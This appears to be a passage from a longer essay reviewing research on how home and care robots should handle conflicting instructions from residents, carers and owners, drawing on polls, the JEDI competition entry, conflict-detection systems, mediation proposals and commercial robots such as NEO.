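A nurse who distrusts a delivery robot can carry the blood sample herself. People who have a robot at home because they can't fetch things for themselves don't have that option, so it matters more to them whose instructions the robot follows.

General-purpose home robots are still new. 苏 (2026), in *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, a Chinese newspaper article about when robots will enter ordinary homes, reported on a test by the company Figure AI, whose robot tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes where it had never trained. It completed about 56 percent of the tasks. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, described NEO, a robot that still needs human help. Most research on sharing a home robot therefore relies on polls, invented scenes and a house set up for experiments.

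### A drink against the doctor's advice

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, asked the public about two patients who depend on a care robot. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) presents the results. The first patient, Emma, is a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too frail to fetch things. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells the robot to bring her alcohol. The second, Jack, is 42 and severely obese, and a stroke has paralyzed his right side. His doctor has advised a healthy diet, but he tells the robot to bring him junk food.

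The dispute is over whether the robot should bring the drink or the food. People can disagree about whether bringing it would do harm, and about whether anyone may overrule the patient by refusing. The think tank tested a third consideration, who owns the robot.

Ownership made a large difference to the answers. Of the 325 responses the think tank received, more than three quarters favored obeying the patient at least some of the time if the patient owned the robot, but fewer than half did if somebody else owned it. Almost half of those who chose "always" for a patient's own robot chose "never" for somebody else's. But when the think tank asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision, people split evenly. Respondents had considered both versions of each case, and the comparison may have suggested to some that ownership ought to matter.

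Suppose Emma's daughter bought the robot, and everyone accepts that it should refuse Emma a drink if and only if the drink would harm her and others are allowed to overrule her. Who owns the robot doesn't affect whether the drink would harm Emma, so ownership can matter only to who is allowed to overrule her.

| | The drink would do harm | Others may overrule Emma | The robot refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
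| Daughter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Emma | No | Yes | No |

The doctor gives advice but thinks the choice is Emma's. Emma once agreed that her family could stop her from harming herself, but she thinks one glass is harmless. Their answers follow the same pattern as the housemates' about the papers. The robot refuses if the three vote on the reasons, and brings the drink if they vote on the outcome. An ownership rule would let the daughter decide, or Emma if she had paid for the robot.

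The three could instead let the doctor decide what is harmful and Emma decide what others may do to her. The robot would then refuse, even though the doctor and Emma both expect it to bring the drink. This is the liberal paradox again, but the surprising result is easier to defend than one based on ownership, because it rests on medical judgment and Emma's consent.

Some poll respondents suggested compromises. One wanted the robot to refuse once or twice and then obey. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to go through the robot's programming together, which would also let both know what to expect before Emma next asks for a drink.

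### A robot that stands in for the mother

The organizers of a competition at RO-MAN 2021, a conference on communication between robots and people, built a simulated home. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) lists its occupants as a single mother who is a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's college-aged boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The home also contains alcohol, the mother's work documents and her handgun. Teams had to propose ethical problems that a robot fetching things there might face, and ways to solve them. Seven teams tried, but only one submitted a full entry.

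That entry was "Jeeves, the Ethically Designed Interface", or JEDI, by four graduate students at the University of Toronto. The robot should prevent harm, respect privacy and act as an extension of the mother, doing only what she would accept. The students turned these principles into five rules:

1. Only an item's owner can have the robot deliver it, but the owner can send it to anyone in the house.
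2. The robot refuses any delivery that would create a hazard.
3. The robot doesn't deliver alcohol when the mother is out.
4. The person who receives an item must know how to handle it without damaging it.
5. The robot refuses if anyone who could be harmed by the item is near the person asking for it.

The team applied these rules to three conflicts.

| Request | Disputed reason | Disputed outcome | What the robot does |
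|---|---|---|---|
| The boyfriend asks for an alcoholic drink | Whether he may drink in this house | He has the drink | Refuses unless the mother makes the request |
| The daughter asks it to give the baby chocolate while the dog is in the room | Whether the dog is at risk | The baby has the chocolate | Refuses |
| The mother asks for sensitive work documents while the others are at home | Whether anyone else may have them | The mother has the documents | Delivers them only to her |

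The mother is close to a dictator in the sense used earlier, though the rules also protect a dog and a baby, who can't give instructions. Most of the rules only forbid deliveries, so they can't contradict one another.

Refusing isn't always safe, though. In Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021), one of the judges, the business ethicist Tae Wan Kim, objects that a robot that gave the gun only to the mother might increase the danger if an armed thief broke in and the daughter needed it to defend herself. The judges also imagined the mother buying her daughter jewelry that could hurt the baby or the dog. As its owner, the daughter could ask for it under the first rule, but the fifth rule would stop the robot from bringing it while either was nearby. The robot could avoid that conflict by taking the jewelry to another room.

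Other criticisms concerned the mother's authority. The judges asked what would happen if she had a long-term girlfriend and the couple had bought the robot together. JEDI has no answer to this because it avoids disagreement between adults by listening to only one of them. Timothy Lee, also a judge, asked what the robot should do if the mother was drunk and made a bad decision.

The organizers also polled 172 people, mostly in the United States. About 43 percent found the solution effective, and about 60 percent disliked its assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good. Fewer people wanted the robot to consider the daughter's or the boyfriend's point of view. Many respondents therefore seem to have wanted some check on the mother without giving the others a say.

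### Noticing a disagreement

JEDI's designers knew in advance who would be in the house and what they might ask for. In a real home, a robot first has to detect that two people want different things. A device that doesn't might obey each person in turn, like a speaker that changes the song with each new request.

People seem to value a service robot's ability to detect conflicts between its users. In an experiment set in a kitchen, Söderlund and Natorina (2024, *Service robots in a multi-party setting*) varied this ability. People considered the robot more useful and rated it more highly overall when it detected conflicts well. But these ratings don't measure whether either user got what they expected, because a robot could be rated highly for noticing a disagreement and still obey whoever spoke last.

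Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *COMMET*, present a system for detecting conflicts that people cause while a robot works. It looks for four kinds:

- The object or place the robot needs is missing.
- Another person tries to instruct the robot or talk to it.
- Another person is using the space or object it needs.
- Something is in the wrong state, such as a closed door or a full container.

The system compares stored examples with the robot's camera image, task and current step, and with a transcript of what people nearby are saying. If the speech closely resembles an example of someone addressing a robot, the system infers that another person wants the robot's attention. Otherwise, it compares the image and task with the examples. If nothing matches well enough, it passes the case to a language model that Li and colleagues trained on such situations.

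| Method | Correct when nothing was wrong | Correct when there was a conflict | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 | 92% | 50% | 5.0 seconds |
| Stored examples alone | 90% | 55% | 0.06 seconds |
| The larger specially trained model alone | 95% | 77% | 2.0 seconds |
| The full system with that model | 95% | 77% | 1.8 seconds |

The stored examples made the system slightly faster but no more accurate than the trained model alone. The system still got nearly a quarter of the conflicts wrong. Those conflicts included missing objects and closed doors, so that error rate doesn't measure how often the system would recognize a disagreement between two people.

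Once the system detects a conflict, it considers only the user's preferences. Before using the robot, the user sees 20 conflicts, chooses a response to each and rates how urgent it is. GPT-4o then uses these answers to predict what the user would want in a new case. In one example, the user has told the robot to put an apple in the sink, but another person is washing their hands there. Whether the apple should go in now depends on how urgent the task is and who has the better claim to the sink. Li and colleagues write that if the user is in a hurry, the best choice is to tell the other person to leave.

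If Ana gave the order while Ben was at the sink, the robot would follow Ana's preferences, even if Ben was in a hurry. If they changed places, it would follow Ben's. This treats them equally in a sense, but it favors whoever gives the robot a task first. Li and colleagues also let the robot ignore a second person's command, pause to talk to them, switch to their task, or inform its user and wait. The user's preferences determine which of these it does, so the second person's instruction counts only if the user wants it to.

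### What a mediator could do

A robot could instead try to help both people reach an agreement. Civit, Stower and colleagues proposed this at a 2024 workshop in *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*. In their example, which resembles Emma's, a nutritionist has told a home robot that its user should consume less sugar, and the user asks for a soda. The disputed outcome is whether the user gets the soda, and the main disagreement behind it is whether health should outweigh what the user wants.

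Civit and colleagues list nine possible actions. They suggest water and a weekly allowance for this example. The other entries in the right-hand column apply their list to the same case, and the weights in that column are invented.

| What the robot does | Result for the soda |
|---|---|
| Waits for the people to agree | No drink for now |
| Picks a preference at random | The user has an even chance of getting the soda |
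| Follows the expert | No soda |
| Finds an intermediate or alternative option | Water |
| Weights the preferences and follows the weightier one | No soda, if the nutritionist has a weight of 3 and the user 1 |
| Weights the preferences and alternates in proportion | One soda for every four requests, with the same weights |
| Uses an optimization method | Depends on what the method maximizes |
| Discusses the matter with one person | The user may say that any cold drink would do |
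| Discusses the matter with everyone | They may agree on a weekly allowance of sodas |

If the robot alternates, even a person with a low weight sometimes gets their way. Alternating works for drinks because the same choice keeps coming up, but once the robot has recycled Chloe's papers, it can't give her a turn by keeping them.

The water solution depends on interpreting the request for a soda as a request for something to drink. This may be right, but a robot that interprets requests so loosely can claim to have satisfied almost anyone, so it would do better to ask.

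Civit and colleagues also describe four levels of explanation. The robot can explain nothing, explain its decision without mentioning anyone else, mention that another person has a conflicting preference, or give that person's reasons. The last level could help people compromise, but the robot would have to know the reasons and reveal them. Civit and colleagues also suggest that the robot could tell a user's nutritionist that the user accepted water but seemed unhappy about it, though the user may not want the nutritionist to hear about every soda.

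Civit and colleagues warn that a user who is refused may lose trust in the robot, ignore its advice and fetch the soda anyway. Emma can't walk to the fridge, so a refusal that would only be a nuisance to someone who can is close to a ban for her. A robot therefore needs a much better reason to refuse her. Civit and colleagues offer their list as a starting point for research and haven't tested which actions people would accept.

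### Rules taught by different people

Some conflicts begin long before the robot acts, such as when a resident teaches it one routine and a carer teaches it another, without either knowing what the other has done. *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference* (Koay, Webster and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that warns people when such routines could conflict.

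Their robot works in a house near the University of Hertfordshire that researchers use for experiments. It follows rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this", and each rule has a priority. When several rules apply, the one with the highest priority runs. Writing P for a rule's set of conditions and π for its priority, Koay and colleagues define two main problems:

- Rule 1 overrides rule 2 if P(1) ⊆ P(2) and π(1) > π(2). Whenever rule 2 could run, rule 1 runs instead.
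- Rule 1 interferes with rule 2 if P(1) ⊆ P(2) and π(1) = π(2). Whenever rule 2 could run, either of them may run.

The symbol ⊆ means that every condition of the first rule is also a condition of the second.

Suppose Ana teaches the robot to put everything away when someone says "clear the table". Chloe later adds a rule that if someone says "clear the table" and there are papers on it, the robot should leave the papers alone. Whenever Chloe's rule applies, Ana's does too, so the priorities decide what happens to the papers.

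| Priorities | What happens when there are papers |
|---|---|
| Ana's rule has the higher priority | Ana's rule always runs, and Chloe's never does |
| The priorities are equal | Either rule may run |
| Chloe's rule has the higher priority | Chloe's rule runs |

People usually understand a specific instruction as an exception to a general one, but this robot follows the exception only if it has a higher priority. The simple teaching screen for ordinary users gives every new rule the same priority, so Chloe couldn't protect her papers by adding an exception. The robot would run whichever rule its database returned first.

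Twenty people aged 26 to 69 tested the warnings. Each played a technician setting up the robot for Ethel, a fictional older woman, and followed instructions that contained two deliberate conflicts. In one, when the kettle was on, the robot was supposed to go to the kitchen with its tray raised, but also to ask whether Ethel was making tea and go to the sofa. The two rules conflicted over where the robot should be, and there was no principle for choosing between them.

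Each participant completed one part of the task with the warnings on and another with them off. They rated the system from 1 to 5.

| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| The system helped me resolve inconsistencies | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| The system helped me understand how behaviors can interfere | 3.8 | 4.45 |

Both differences were statistically significant, with effect sizes of 0.60 and 0.57, which Koay and colleagues consider moderate. General usability ratings barely changed, at 78 out of 100 without warnings and 80 with them. The researchers found no sign that people who had programmed robots before benefited more, but a study this small could easily miss such a difference.

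Each participant worked alone, so no two teachers disagreed. In a real home, the carer might see the warning while the resident, who taught the older rule, did not. The household would need to decide whether the carer may change that rule and whether the robot should tell the resident.

The tool also compares the conditions of rules, not their results. Suppose a carer teaches the robot to close the bedroom window at nine in the evening, and the resident teaches it to open the window whenever the room is hot. Neither set of conditions contains the other, so the tool gives no warning, even though the rules conflict on a hot evening. One of the deliberate clashes had the reverse problem. When the fridge was open, one rule sent the robot to the kitchen and another had it announce that the door was open, but a robot could easily do both. Comparing the end states that rules produce would detect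 the window clash and show that the fridge rules are compatible.

### Safety before privacy

Even if a household agrees on what matters most, its robot may default to a different priority. The planning models that Han and colleagues tested did no better than chance, on average, when told to prioritize a value that conflicted with their usual choice. When the requested value matched their usual choice, they were right 65 to 80 percent of the time, which suggests that they were mostly making their usual choice regardless of the instruction.

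In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The dispute is over whether the robot should next clean the floor, for physical safety, or try to calm her, for emotional support. Models usually favored safety and fitting in with people's routines, and gave less weight to privacy.

The public may not share this order of priorities. In the JEDI poll, more people seemed to value privacy than physical safety. Perhaps they doubted that a home robot could cause physical harm, or had data breaches in mind. All of them lived in the United States or Canada, so people elsewhere might answer differently. Still, a household that cares strongly about privacy can't assume that its robot will prioritize it, or that telling the robot to do so once will be enough.

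Even when the models correctly identified which value an action served, they chose correctly in at most 29 percent of the conflicting cases, so misunderstanding the scenes doesn't fully explain their failure to follow instructions. Training helped much more. After Han and colleagues trained a small version of Qwen3-VL on scenes from their collection, its accuracy on conflicting cases rose from 18 to 78 percent. On a different set of questions about values, its accuracy rose only from 48 to 53.5 percent. All the models came from families that researchers use in robotics, and most were small, so larger ones may follow such instructions better.

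A robot that follows instructions well still needs a way to determine whose values to prioritize. About 37 percent of the test scenes show two or more people, but each test requires the model to prioritize a single value, as if the people had already agreed on it.

### What owners can control

*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) presented 1X's NEO, launched in October 2025, as a humanoid robot that would automate everyday chores. In 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), "you" means the individual who places the order. A sales contract has to name a buyer, so this doesn't mean that only the buyer may instruct the robot. But the controls described by news outlets also center on the owner. According to The Robot Report, owners can give NEO a list of chores, schedule them, and book a remote human operator to guide it through a chore it hasn't learned.

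The Jerusalem Post reported that, at first, human operators would do most of the work remotely. An app lets the owner decide when an operator can take control and what tasks to do. The owner can also set areas the robot must not enter and have it blur people so the operator can't see them.

These choices also affect other residents. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* raised concerns about images of everyone in a household, including children. A flatmate who didn't buy the robot may care as much as the owner about who looks through its camera. The product's description mentions guests mainly as people NEO can open the door for, and they may not know that an operator could be watching when it does.

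No-go areas would be an easy way to give other residents some control, at least over their own bedrooms. Shared rooms are harder, because if any resident could ban the robot from the kitchen, one person could stop it from washing everybody's dishes.

苏 described a robot dog from China Mobile that takes account of the weather and its owner's habits, and turns on the air conditioning when the owner comes home. The owner can also tell it to do things "the way I usually do". In a family, the robot would have to recognize who was speaking. If two people came home together and one liked the room cool and the other warm, knowing both their habits wouldn't be enough for the robot to choose a temperature.

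### Predictions that nobody recorded

None of these household studies recorded what each resident expected before the robot acted and then compared it with the result. Respondents to the care-robot poll, who weren't Emma or Jack, said what a robot should do, which is a normative expectation. The JEDI judges assessed a set of rules in a simulated home. Söderlund and Natorina measured opinions of the robot, and Han and colleagues used language models to write the residents' reactions.

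Two of the studies came closer. Li and colleagues collect preferred responses in advance, but from only one user. Koay's participants tested whether the robot did what it was supposed to do, but they took the expected outcome from an assignment sheet.

A study of real households could fill this gap without complicated equipment. Before each task, researchers would ask each resident separately where they expected a few disputed things to end up, where they wanted them, and where they felt entitled to have them. After the task, they would compare the answers with what the robot did. Predictions alone wouldn't be enough, because a boyfriend who had learned JEDI's rules would no longer expect a drink but might still want one.

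The questions could also change people's behavior. Someone who has just said where they expect their papers to end up may move them. To test this, the researchers could question a random subset of households in advance and check whether residents of the other households left more belongings in the robot's way.
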